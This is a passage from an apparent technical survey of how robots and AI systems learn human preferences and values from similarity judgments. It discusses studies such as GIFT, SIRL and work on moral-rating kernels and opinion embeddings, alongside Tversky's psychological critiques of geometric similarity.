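Language models can supply some of this knowledge without asking the user. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses one to apply a learned reward to objects the robot has never seen. Suppose someone demonstrates packing a paintbrush for an art class. GIFT gives the language model descriptions of the demonstrations and of other motions in the same scene, and prompts it for an intent that explains the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When modelling clay later appears on the table, the language model judges whether the clay serves the same intent. If so, the robot treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and uses its old reward unchanged. Otherwise, it treats the clay as an irrelevant object.

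In effect, the language model answers a similarity question for the person. An image-based measure might match the paintbrush with a broomstick because they look alike, and a text-based one might match it with a toothbrush because their names are similar. The language model can match it with clay because both are used to make art.

Amin and colleagues tested GIFT on four tasks with a pool of more than 50 objects, and measured how often the reward picked the trajectory that a simulated person preferred. GIFT beat the best alternative by 20 per cent on packing a bag and storing items in a drawer, and by 7 per cent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The alternatives included the same language model without the inferred intent, so inferring the intent helped.

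Merker and colleagues use a language model for a narrower job. Their robot looks for features that vary unusually widely across demonstrations and asks about them by name. To decide what counts as unusual, it simulates demonstrators who pay attention to each feature and others who ignore it. If the spread in a person's demonstrations is four times as likely from someone who ignores the feature, and both cases were assumed equally likely beforehand, there is an 80 per cent chance that the person ignored it.

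Features that nobody cares about vary widely too, so in a simulation with eight features, four of them irrelevant, the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether "a typical human" would consider each one necessary for the task. The robot then ignored the ones GPT-5.2 labeled unnecessary. With this filter, it still learned rewards at least as well as a robot that asked about random features, whether one or two features were neglected.

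The evidence from real people is weaker. In the study with 12 participants, the robot always named the correct feature, so the study didn't test the detection step. The improvement of 0.021 also depended on giving the named feature extra weight in the new demonstrations, and without that weighting, the same demonstrations made the reward worse by 0.017. People didn't find the task significantly less demanding when the robot named a feature. Five preferred having the robot name a feature, five preferred to watch the robot's own attempt before correcting it, and two preferred no guidance.

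### Who has to know what

The methods mostly differ in who has to know which features matter.

| Method | What the person does | Does she have to know the feature? | What someone else has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity queries | Picks the two most alike of three motions | No | Motions that vary in the right ways |
| CLEA | Tries out options that interest her | No | A large library of options that are easy to skim |
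| Feature traces | Guides the arm from where the feature is strong to where it is weak | Yes, but not in words | The right kind of input for each feature |
| Environment edits | Moves objects until the motion is acceptable | She has to know which object is the problem | The types and properties of objects |
| Calibrated features | Says which of two states respects a named feature better | Yes, by name | A list of features she understands |
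| GIFT | Demonstrates the task | No | Descriptions of objects and motions, and a language model |
| Targeted explanations | Demonstrates again with a named feature in mind | No, the robot names it | A list that includes the neglected feature, and a language model if the list is long |

If the owner can say she wants the mug kept away from the laptop, a few feature traces or a sentence will probably teach the robot faster than hundreds of similarity queries. Similarity queries are most useful when she can't say what bothers her about a motion, or when nobody thought to list the feature. CLEA is also attractive in these cases, provided she is still exploring what the robot can do.

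### When the language model is wrong about the user

A wrong guess does the least damage when the user can notice it. If a robot says it is unsure about the laptop when the real problem is the tilt of the mug, the user can hear the mistake. In the study by Merker and colleagues, each extra demonstration took about 17 seconds, so the mistake would waste perhaps a minute of the user's time.

The filter that removes features can do more harm, because the owner never sees the decision. Suppose a bowl on the table belonged to her grandmother, and she wants the robot to stay well away from it. The researchers instructed the language model to reject a feature if it is unclear whether it would matter, and they counted the bowl among the irrelevant objects. If the model rejected the bowl, the robot would never ask about it and would attribute her detours around it to other features or to noise. The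 simulated people in the experiment didn't care about the bowl, so the results can't show how much harm this kind of mistake would do.

With GIFT, a wrong guess about the person's intent can affect every new object. If the person meant "set aside painting supplies" and the language model inferred "pack art supplies", the robot will also pack the clay. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may choose the wrong level of generality, and that GIFT cannot yet hold back when its guess is uncertain. They suggest asking the user more questions in such cases. Since the inferred intent is a short sentence, the robot could also show it to the user before acting.

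A guess based on what a typical person prefers may often be wrong for a particular person. In the study by Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, six of the 12 participants shared roughly the same preference about how sharpness should affect the robot's distance from a person, and the other six were split among five variations. For the stove, seven agreed and the other five each had a different variation. Even a perfect guess at the most common preference would have suited only six or seven of the 12. These disagreements were about how context should change a feature, and people may agree more about which features matter. A better language model would have more information about bowls in general, but someone would still have to tell it whose bowl this was.

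Similarity queries can have this problem too. SIRL pools everyone's answers, so if only one person in ten cares about a bowl, the shared representation may leave it out. But that person can answer more queries, and her answers can reveal a feature that nobody listed.

So the methods could be combined. A language model could propose a list of features, and the owner could answer a few dozen similarity queries about trips that the list treats as nearly identical. If her answers follow a consistent pattern that the listed features can't predict, the list is missing a feature, and she could teach it with feature traces. Nobody seems to have tested this combination.

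## Does a human-like sense of similarity help a machine learn values?

The robots in earlier sections had to learn people's preferences about things such as height and distance. People also judge written opinions, pictures, and actions described in words. Researchers have tested whether a machine learns these judgments better when its sense of similarity matches people's. It often does, but much depends on whether the similarity reflects what people value.

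### Learning moral ratings through a kernel

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) studied agents that learn which actions people approve of by trying them. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, buying a coffee, and refusing to pay a taxi driver. Twenty people rated the morality of each action from 0 to 100. Other groups of 20 rated the same actions for nine more qualities, including fairness, honesty and difficulty.

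Another 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, also from 0 to 100, without being told which aspects to compare. Wynn and colleagues averaged the ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs, about 23 per pair. Triplets are meant to avoid absolute judgments like these, but averaging removes much of the noise.

The agent uses similarities as a kernel, which is a function that gives a similarity for any two items. Mathematically, a kernel is the dot product of two embeddings, so a table of similarities can stand in for a representation that nobody has written down. The agent predicts the score of a new action from the actions it has tried:

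$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{k}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{y}$$

Here $\mathbf{y}$ lists the scores so far, $\mathbf{k}$ lists the new action's similarity to each earlier action, and $K$ contains the similarities among the earlier actions. The inverse of $K$ stops the agent from counting the same evidence twice when two earlier actions are nearly identical.

Suppose the agent scored 20 for stealing the quarter and 80 for buying the coffee, which are −30 and +30 relative to the midpoint of 50. It now considers refusing to pay the taxi driver. If refusing has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.1 to buying the coffee, and those two actions have a similarity of 0.1 to each other, the formula gives −23. The agent therefore predicts a score of 27 and avoids the action without trying it.

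If the two similarities were swapped, the agent would predict 73 and might well refuse to pay. A kernel based on description length makes this kind of mistake. The taxi description has 55 characters, the coffee description 47 and the theft description 38, so by length, cheating the driver is closer to buying a coffee than to stealing.

### What the agents learned

Wynn and colleagues gave otherwise identical agents tables of similarities from 20 language models, one model per agent. They measured each model's alignment by the rank correlation between its similarities and people's. The correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model matched people only loosely.

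At each of 1,000 steps, the agent chose one of ten actions and received a slightly noisy version of that action's human score. It learned on 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. The kernel stayed fixed throughout, much as SIRL freezes its representation before learning a reward.

The table shows how a model's alignment correlated with the agent's results. A low-scoring choice is an action that people rated below 50, which for morality means a harmful one.

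| Value | Mean score while learning | Low-scoring choices while learning | Mean score on new actions | Low-scoring choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
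| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

Alignment helped most with new actions, where the agent could rely only on similarity. It helped less during learning, because an agent with a poor kernel can still find out which of 25 actions are good by trying them.

For morality, integrity, loyalty and compassion, agents with better-aligned kernels made slightly more low-scoring choices while learning. Wynn and colleagues found that the extra choices scored just below 50, while choices scoring near zero became much rarer. An agent that avoids theft but sometimes makes a mildly unfair demand is arguably safer, although it would rank worse on a simple count of bad actions.

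The paper reports p values below 0.0001 for nearly all these correlations. But with only 20 models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be significant even at the 5 per cent level, so the p values presumably treat repeated runs of the same model as independent. If each model is counted only once, the correlation with mean score on new actions is significant for six of the ten values, and the correlation with mean score while learning is significant for none.

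In another experiment, Wynn and colleagues gradually blended each model's similarities with the human ones, and every model's performance improved. This is better evidence that alignment causes the improvement, since it rules out the possibility that better-aligned models did well only because they were better models in general.

The direct evidence on learning speed comes only from simulation, where better-aligned agents needed fewer steps to settle on the best action (correlations of −0.61 to −0.74). Agents with badly corrupted kernels did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity. But the simulated kernel was computed from the moral scores, so two actions counted as alike when they were equally good. This is closer to RAPL's preference-based similarity than to the similarity people reported in the survey.

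The benefit may also be small for language models that have already learned a lot about human morality. Wynn and colleagues had nine of them choose actions directly from the text. Most averaged fewer than one immoral choice per run, so the task was too easy to show much difference between them, and alignment had a correlation of only 0.10 with their mean score.

### Difficulty and the length of a sentence

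Difficulty was the exception on new actions. Wynn and colleagues report that better-aligned agents had no statistically significant advantage in predicting how hard people would find an action. They suspect that difficulty depends too much on each person's abilities to be part of a shared representation.

The paper's control experiment makes this explanation less convincing. An agent that used the human similarities directly scored 66 for difficulty on new actions, compared with 43 for an agent that used a kernel based on description length. Human similarity judgments therefore seem to contain information about difficulty. The prediction that failed was that a language model closer to those judgments would do better than one further away.

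As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded agents for choosing long descriptions and compared the two kernels. This tested whether human similarity helps with any reward, even one unrelated to values.

| Kernel | Reward | Mean score while learning | Low-scoring choices while learning | Mean score on new actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 38 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 594 | 51.6 |
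| Human | Length | 70.2 | 72 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 31 | 44.3 |

During learning, each kernel did better on the reward it suited. The length kernel was useless for learning morality, and the machine using it made 594 immoral choices in 1,000 steps. On new actions, though, the length kernel did slightly worse than the human kernel even when the reward was length. Wynn and colleagues attribute this to a few unlucky splits of the actions, and say that the length kernel usually matched or beat the human one in additional runs.

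One set of similarity ratings helped agents learn several values, which is the goal of SIRL's shared representation. But the ten values are probably far from independent, since a cruel action is likely to score badly on compassion, morality and fairness. Wynn and colleagues also took all 50 actions from the justice category of an ethics dataset. People comparing unreasonable demands and petty thefts could hardly avoid thinking about right and wrong, so their similarity ratings may already have included moral judgments.

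### When partly human is worse than not human

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, argue that a moderately human-like representation can be worse than one that is hardly human-like at all. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a student through triplets, such as "it is more like a cat than a truck". The student interprets each triplet in its own representation, where a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the teacher's answers come out reversed. Each answer then carries

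$$1 + \varepsilon \log_2 \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With 10 per cent reversed, an answer carries 0.53 bits, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as a perfectly aligned one. With 30 per cent reversed, it needs 8.4 times as many, and with 50 per cent it learns nothing. With 90 per cent reversed, it is back to 1.9 times, because a student that knows it is usually wrong can flip every answer. Plotted against alignment, performance should therefore have a U shape.

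To test this, they compared 491 vision networks with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments. They also measured few-shot learning, which here means learning new categories from 1 to 80 examples each. The networks most aligned with the human judgments did best, and those with low alignment generally did better than those in the middle. The same pattern appeared when the networks had to recognise familiar objects in unusual pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks at each level of alignment.

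| Pictures | Highest alignment | Closest to average | Lowest alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 62% | 39% | 51% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These gaps are large, but each figure is based on only five networks. Across all 491 networks, alignment predicted about 20 per cent of the variation in learning from one example per category. The effect was smaller on pictures of clothing and smaller still on handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures used to measure alignment.

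The theory may not explain the left side of the U. It says that a student with low alignment does well because it disagrees with the teacher on nearly every triplet, and it's hard to believe that a network trained on photographs would do that. The data analysis also put the bottom of the U at the average alignment of the 491 networks, whereas the theory puts it at 50 per cent agreement. A simpler explanation is that some training methods produce good features that are organised differently from ours. The BEiT family of networks, for example, had very low alignment but learned well from few examples.

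Whatever its cause, this pattern should concern anyone who collects similarity answers on a small budget. Sucholutsky and Griffiths suggest that if high alignment is impractical, it may be better not to pursue alignment at all. However, their study compared different networks rather than following one network as its alignment rose. Wynn and colleagues blended in human similarities step by step and reported improvement for every model.

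### Same words, opposite opinion

Similarity can also mislead a machine when it reflects the wording of a text instead of the opinion behind it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, studied this problem on online platforms where people write opinions about public issues and vote on each other's. A platform might want to group people who agree, or predict someone's vote on a statement they haven't seen. An easy way is to embed each text with a standard language encoder and treat texts with nearby embeddings as agreeing.

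The similarity between statements predicts real votes to some extent. People approved of the statements most similar to their own 15 to 20 percentage points more often than the least similar ones. Given a person's own statement and two others, the best encoder Blair and colleagues examined identified which of the two the person preferred 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

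They then built 875 triplets to separate opinion from wording. In one, a participant had written that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. GPT-4o, a language model, rewrote the statement twice. One version kept almost every word but changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place". The other kept the opinion but reworded it as an argument for secular legislation. The encoder gave the reversed opinion a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the matching opinion 0.82. It rated the matching opinion as more similar in 48.3 per cent of all the triplets, and three other popular encoders did so in 26.7, 8.2 and 6.3 per cent.

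Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the difference between the two similarities into two parts:

$$s(a,p) - s(a,n) = \Delta_S + \Delta_T$$

$a$ is the person's own statement, $p$ is the statement she prefers and $n$ is the other one. $\Delta_S$ measures how much closer $p$ is to $a$ than $n$ is in opinion, and $\Delta_T$ measures the same for everything else, such as wording and style. People who agree often use the same words, so on ordinary data both parts tend to be positive and the encoder appears to understand opinions. The total of −0.05 in the example above could be the sum of +0.10 for opinion and −0.15 for wording. Halving the weight on wording would then correct the answer.

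Their remedy is to train the encoder on triplets in which opinion and wording conflict. They generated a pool of these triplets from 2,000 public issues. Each training run used only 750 triplets, with a Bradley–Terry loss on the difference in similarity. Accuracy on the 875 test triplets rose from 48.3 to 80.0 per cent. Most of the gain depended on the conflict, because training on triplets in which opinion and wording agreed raised accuracy only to 59.3 per cent.

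The improvement on real votes was much smaller, from 65.2 to 68.6 per cent. Predictions improved for 52 per cent of participants and got worse for 31 per cent. Real votes are the better test, because GPT-4o produced both the training triplets and the 875 test triplets from the same instructions, and the encoder may partly have learned to ignore one style of rewriting. After training, two of the four encoders were still right on less than a third of the test triplets.

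If votes on a topic are available, Blair and colleagues propose a simpler method, which leaves the encoder unchanged and uses some participants' votes to learn a linear map from its output to 20 numbers. This gives an ideal-point model that treats a person's own statement as their ideal. The model correctly predicted 77.6 per cent of preferences for people whose votes it had not seen. It also got 81.1 per cent of the 875 triplets right without training on any like them. It needed about 50 labelled comparisons on a topic to predict real votes better than the retrained encoder.

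The success of a linear map means that the encoder already represented people's opinions but gave them too little weight, much as a robot's representation might include its distance from a laptop at too small a scale.

Like RAPL, this method derives distances from preferences, but it can combine the preferences of people who disagree. Supporters and opponents of a law can share one map because each person's own statement determines her position on it, with the two groups at opposite ends. Two statements that a person rejects for different reasons can stay far apart because other people's votes distinguish them.

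Nobody in this study rated similarity, so the study is evidence against standard text encoders, not against human judgments. People asked how alike the "legal" and "illegal" statements are might well notice that they contradict each other, or they might call them similar because both are about religion and the law.

### Tuning vision models on human judgments

Researchers have also retrained large image networks on people's similarity judgments, partly because making a network bigger doesn't reliably make it more human-like. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger networks classified photographs more accurately but did not consistently agree more with people about which of three images was the odd one out.

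Retraining a network to match human similarity judgments can also make it worse at other tasks. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that a naive transformation has this effect, while gLocal, a method Muttenthaler and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps or slightly improves performance. gLocal changes the overall arrangement of the network's representation to fit human judgments but preserves which images are close neighbours. This may help because people's answers about very different objects contain little information about fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, so an unrestricted fit could distort them.

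In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) broadly tested what networks gain and lose from training on human similarity judgments. They retrained several well-known networks with a triplet loss on 20,000 triplets of computer-generated images on which all the raters agreed. The images in each triplet showed roughly the same kind of thing but differed in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects.

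The retrained networks did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on counting objects, 27 of 36 on estimating depth, and 16 of 20 on dividing a picture into its parts. They were also better at finding pictures of a particular object and at choosing examples to help another model classify images. All four losses in dividing up pictures came from DINOv2, on datasets that were involved in its original training. Retraining may have weakened its fit to images it already handled well.

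The clearest loss was in classifying natural photographs, which the original networks were already good at. This makes sense because if all three images in a triplet show a dog, the network learns about poses and layouts from the answers, but nothing about what separates dogs from wolves.

In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments* (2024), Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues collected odd-one-out answers at several levels, from broad categories to fine distinctions. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* introduces AligNet, a retraining method that concentrates on what objects are and how they are related. Google DeepMind (2025), which helped to develop AligNet, says it makes networks more robust and better at generalising. AligNet had very little effect on how well networks judged the similarity of small image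 patches, although most improved slightly. Training on answers about what things are therefore seems to do little to help a network judge low-level visual detail.

### Matching the similarity to the value

People's wishes about a scene often depend on the features these vision tasks test, though the tasks don't test values themselves. For example, someone who wants the plates spaced evenly on a table cares about layout and number. The triplets that Sundaram and colleagues used, which capture similarity at a level between fine pixel detail and broad meaning, should suit such wishes. The researchers found that these mid-level judgments improved other tasks more than judgments about pixel detail or broad meaning did.

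If people need to understand what a network has learned, broad categories may matter more than fine visual similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found that people could more easily interpret the features of networks whose broad similarity judgments matched people's, while agreement on fine visual similarity made no clear difference. The reported p values imply that only about six networks were compared, too few to rule out a moderate effect of fine similarity.

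People's overall sense of similarity seems to work well for learning the moral qualities of actions. People comparing two actions probably think about the kind of act each one is, such as a theft or a broken promise, and morality, integrity and loyalty depend heavily on that. Enjoyability depends more on the person, and it had the weakest positive correlation on new actions in the study by Wynn and colleagues. They suggest that matching one individual's representation might help with such personal values, but they had only averaged ratings.

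For opinions on a disputed issue, a similarity measure needs to place people on different sides far apart, and votes are the most direct source for learning it. General training can still help. When Blair and colleagues fitted their map for each topic on top of the retrained encoder, accuracy rose from 81.1 to 87.4 per cent on the 875 triplets, but only from 77.6 to 78.0 per cent on real votes. So once a topic has enough votes, the general training mainly helps with statements whose wording is misleading.

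## Do people judge similarity as the method assumes?

SIRL treats every answer as a noisy reading of one fixed set of distances. It therefore assumes that the similarity between two trips with the mug doesn't depend on which third trip is shown with them. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1970s and have found many exceptions. Some hardly matter for SIRL, because a choice among three pairs can't reveal them. A more serious problem is that people change what they pay attention to from one question to the next.

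### Points in a space or lists of features

On the geometric view, things are points in a mental space, and similar things are close together. The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed in 1987 that similarity falls exponentially with distance:

$$\text{sim}(A,B) = e^{-d(A,B)}$$

The similarity is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.37 at a distance of 1, and 0.14 at a distance of 2. A distance has to obey three rules. An item is at distance zero from itself, A is as far from B as B is from A, and the direct route from A to C is never longer than the route through B.

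The geometric view does not specify how differences in several features combine. SIRL uses squared straight-line distance. Hyman and Well found in *Perceptual separability and spatial models* that straight-line distance fits judgments of single patches of colour. Adding up the differences may fit better for simple items that vary in ways people see as distinct. Height and distance from a laptop seem distinct in this way.

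Suppose trip B differs from trip A by 3 units in both features, and trip C differs from A by 5 units in height alone. The straight-line distances from A are about 4.2 for B and 5 for C, so B is more similar to A. Adding the differences instead gives 6 for B and 5 for C, which makes C more similar. A network can imitate addition by spreading one feature over many numbers. For example, if ten numbers represent the mug's height and switch from 0 to 1 one at a time as it rises, the squared distance between two heights equals the number of steps between them. SIRL has little room to do this because its representation has only six numbers for all features.

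Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people often compare lists of features instead. In his contrast model, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

Here $A \cap B$ contains the features that both items have, $A - B$ those that only $a$ has, and $B - A$ those that only $b$ has. The function $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

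For example, if each stroke of a block letter is a feature that counts 1, E has four features and F has three of the same four. With $\theta = 1$, $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the similarity of F to E is 3 − 0 − 0.2 = 2.8, while the similarity of E to F is 3 − 0.8 − 0 = 2.2. Tversky expected $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$ because people focus on the subject of a comparison, so the subject's extra features count more.

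### Is A as similar to B as B is to A?

Tversky tested this prediction with 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. For one pair, 66 of 69 students preferred to say that North Korea is similar to Red China rather than the reverse. Two other groups of 77 rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings were significantly higher when the less prominent country came first.

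The effect also appears when people aren't asked how similar things are. In another experiment, 32 people saw two letters flash up one after the other and said whether they were the same. They wrongly said "same" 17.1 per cent of the time when the letter they were judging was part of the standard letter, as F is part of E, and 12.4 per cent of the time when the standard was part of the letter they were judging.

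These differences are real but fairly small, and Tversky called symmetry a useful approximation in many contexts. SIRL also avoids the issue, because the question "which two are most alike?" doesn't single out one item as the subject of the comparison. Tversky expected $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be equal for questions of this kind, which makes similarity symmetric.

Even an anchored question, such as "is A more like B or like C?", would not reveal the asymmetry in his model. If the prominence of separate features simply adds up, the formula becomes

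$$S(a,b) = (\theta + \alpha + \beta) f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A) - \beta f(B)$$

The term $\alpha f(A)$ is the same for both options, so it can't affect the choice. Replacing it with $\beta f(A)$ gives a symmetric measure that predicts the same answers. Mixing the two kinds of question could still be a problem, because the weights may differ from one kind to the other.

Other asymmetries could show up in anchored answers. If A is more like B than like C, B is more like C than like A, and C is more like A than like B, no symmetric distance fits all three answers. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) offers an index of how well a set of judgments meets the conditions that symmetry requires. Researchers could calculate it before fitting an embedding.

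### When A is like B and B is like C

Tversky's example against the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour, comes from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Tversky offered this as a reason to doubt that similarity judgments follow the rule, but he did not measure these similarities.

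Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, did. Under Shepard's law, adding distances means multiplying similarities, so the rule becomes

$$\text{sim}(A,C) \ge \text{sim}(A,B) \times \text{sim}(B,C)$$

In the experiment, 431 people recruited online rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 9, and the ratings were then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose someone gives a 7 to both razor and knife, and knife and fork. Both similarities become 0.75, so the similarity of razor and fork should be at least their product, 0.56. A rating of 4, which becomes 0.375, would break the rule.

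Among the people whose ratings Yearsley and colleagues kept, 59 per cent broke the rule for razor, knife and fork, and 41 per cent broke it for Jamaica, Cuba and Russia. Random ratings would break it 25 per cent of the time. The rate was significantly above 25 per cent for 10 of 21 triplets of general items and 4 of 19 triplets of countries. The researchers had chosen triplets that seemed likely to break the rule, so these figures don't show how common violations are. The test also assumes that equal steps on the rating scale are equal steps in similarity, and that a rating of 1 means no similarity.

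Three-way choices can't reveal such violations, because they depend only on the order of the distances. Suppose the distances are 1 for Jamaica and Cuba, 1.5 for Cuba and Russia, and 5 for Jamaica and Russia. Adding 3 to each gives 4, 4.5 and 8, which obey the rule and lead to the same choice. Adding a large enough constant removes the violations for any number of items. But it also makes the distances more nearly equal, and points that are nearly equidistant need almost as many dimensions as there are items. A network with six numbers may therefore have to get some answers wrong.

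SIRL's measure, squared distance, also violates the triangle inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. This is harmless, since squaring doesn't change which pair is closest.

A related finding could matter more for robots. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, studied items that differ in two clearly separate attributes, including house plants, parallelograms and schematic faces. They found that two items that differ in both attributes seem less alike than the separate differences predict. To compare the differences, they also had to assume that distances add up along a straight line, so they concluded that this assumption and the triangle inequality can't both hold for separable attributes. The effect appeared in ratings, classification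 and recognition errors.

A mug's owner would then judge two trips at exactly the same height to be extra similar, and this bonus would disappear as soon as the heights differed. An embedding that changes smoothly with height could not easily reproduce that jump. Exact matches are rare among randomly generated trips, but they would be common if a designer held some features fixed.

### The other items on the screen

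In another of Tversky's experiments, two groups of 35 students chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, but the third option differed.

| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose the third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

When Poland was an option alongside Sweden and Hungary, it drew attention to political systems, because Poland and Hungary were both communist, and people tended to match Austria with Sweden. Replacing Poland with Norway drew attention to geography instead. Among people who chose either Sweden or Hungary, 58 per cent chose Sweden when Poland was the other option, and 19 per cent did when it was Norway. A softmax over fixed distances predicts the same percentage in both cases. This 39-point shift was much larger than the average of 9 percentage points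 over 20 such pairs of questions.

Fixed points can't represent this kind of change. The change is also hard to spot in SIRL's data, because the robot compares the distance from A to B with the distance from A to C only when the three trips are A, B and C. The third trip never varies within that comparison, so the problem appears only when answers to different questions contradict each other.

Suppose trip A matches trip B in height, trip C in distance from the laptop, and trip D in tilt. Shown A, B and C, the owner notices height and picks A and B. Shown A, C and D, she notices the laptop and picks A and C. Shown A, B and D, she notices tilt and picks A and D. To fit all three answers, A would have to be closer to B than to C, closer to C than to D, and closer to D than to B, which is impossible. SIRL has to treat at least one answer as a mistake, and repeating the questions won't help.

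Similarity judgments depend on the whole pool of items too. Tversky had people rate the similarity of pairs of neighbouring countries, either all from one continent or half from Europe and half from the Americas. Average similarity was higher in the mixed lists, presumably because being European adds little to two countries' similarity when every country on the list is European. In the same way, if every trip in a robot's pool is slow, people may never consider speed when judging how alike two trips are.

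In an embedding, a feature that two items share adds nothing to the distance between them. But Gati and Tversky, in *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, found that two figures seemed more similar when both were given an extra attribute with the same value. If all three trips in a query share that attribute, the similarity of each pair presumably increases by about the same amount, so the choice stays the same.

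The wording of the question may also matter. When Tversky asked one group which of two pairs was more similar, 67 per cent chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. When he asked another group which pair was more different, 70 per cent also chose West and East Germany. He attributed this to people giving more weight to shared features when they look for similarities and to distinctive features when they look for differences. Bobu and colleagues treat picking the two most similar of three trips as equivalent to picking the odd one out. The two tasks are logically equivalent, but they might produce somewhat different representations.

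### Similar in what respect?

In 1972, the philosopher Nelson Goodman made the more basic objection that calling two things similar means nothing until someone says in what respect, because any two things share endless properties and differ in endless others. "John is similar to Bill" conveys little until the speaker adds that both are keen chess players. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner recount in *Respects for Similarity* that Goodman called "is similar to" little more than "a blank to be filled".

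If Goodman is right, a robot that asks which two trips are most alike has left out the important part of the question, which is the respect in which they are alike. Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is very flexible, but argue that people choose the respect in systematic ways. The comparison itself brings some properties to mind and makes others less important. In their study, nobody who was asked about chocolate bars alone mentioned that cinemas sell them, but this was the most common answer when people compared chocolate bars with popcorn.

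In one of their experiments, 24 students listed similarities and differences between drawings. One drawing could be seen as having three or four prongs, and people tended to give it the same number as the unambiguous object beside it. Across 17 ambiguous drawings, people gave the reading that matched the neighbouring picture about 16 times per drawing and the other reading about five times, so the features they listed depended partly on the comparison. *On the similarity of features* takes this criticism further, arguing that people identify features through similarity, which means nobody can define them in advance.

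In another experiment, students rated the similarity of word pairs from 1 to 9. Black and white scored 2.2 when shown alone, but 4.0 when red was also on the screen and people rated black against both white and red. Black and white are opposites when considered alone, but next to red they are alike in being colourless. People rated sunrise as more similar to sunbeam than to sunset when they saw the pairs separately, but as more similar to sunset when they saw all three words.

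People also have to decide which part of one item corresponds to which part of another. Medin and colleagues describe a study with two pictures. In the first, a woman is receiving something, and in the second, a woman is giving something to a squirrel. People who had first judged the pictures' similarity tended to match the woman in the first picture to the squirrel in the second, because both were receiving something. Someone comparing two robot motions may likewise match the moments when the arm passes the laptop, even if those moments come at different times.

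This reply answers Goodman but doesn't show that SIRL's assumption holds. If people choose respects systematically, a model that takes all three items into account could predict their answers, but a model with one fixed distance per pair will still miss part of the pattern. People may also systematically notice something that has little to do with what they want from the robot.

### What people found hard about comparing robot motions

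Some of Bobu and colleagues' participants struggled when height and distance from the laptop both changed, which happens often with random trips. If two features vary independently and each is equally likely to favour any of the three pairs as the most similar, they favour different pairs in two thirds of the triples. With four features, all four agree in only one triple in 27. The simulated person didn't have this difficulty because it could calculate the distances between trips.

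A person without a fixed rule for weighing height against distance has to improvise one. She may base it on what she wants the robot to do, and then her answer depends on her preferences, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge.

The user study is a weak test of whether people's preferences influence their similarity judgments. Participants answered the similarity queries before learning which preference they had to act on, so they had no reason yet to want the mug high or low. An owner who uses the robot every day does have such preferences. A better test would assign opposite preferences to two groups before the queries, then compare their answers about the same trips.

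Hearing about the two features in advance may also have made people's answers more uniform than they would be in a real home. For example, someone who would otherwise have noticed how jerkily the arm moved was in effect told to look at something else.

Some participants also judged similarity differently depending on the viewing angle, because they watched three-dimensional motion on a flat screen. Two trips at different heights can look identical from directly above. Participants could rotate the view, but SIRL's network receives only the trajectories, not the view that led to each answer. People readily interpreted an ambiguous drawing to match its neighbour, so an unclear view might also make two trips seem more alike than they are.

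### How consistent are people's answers?

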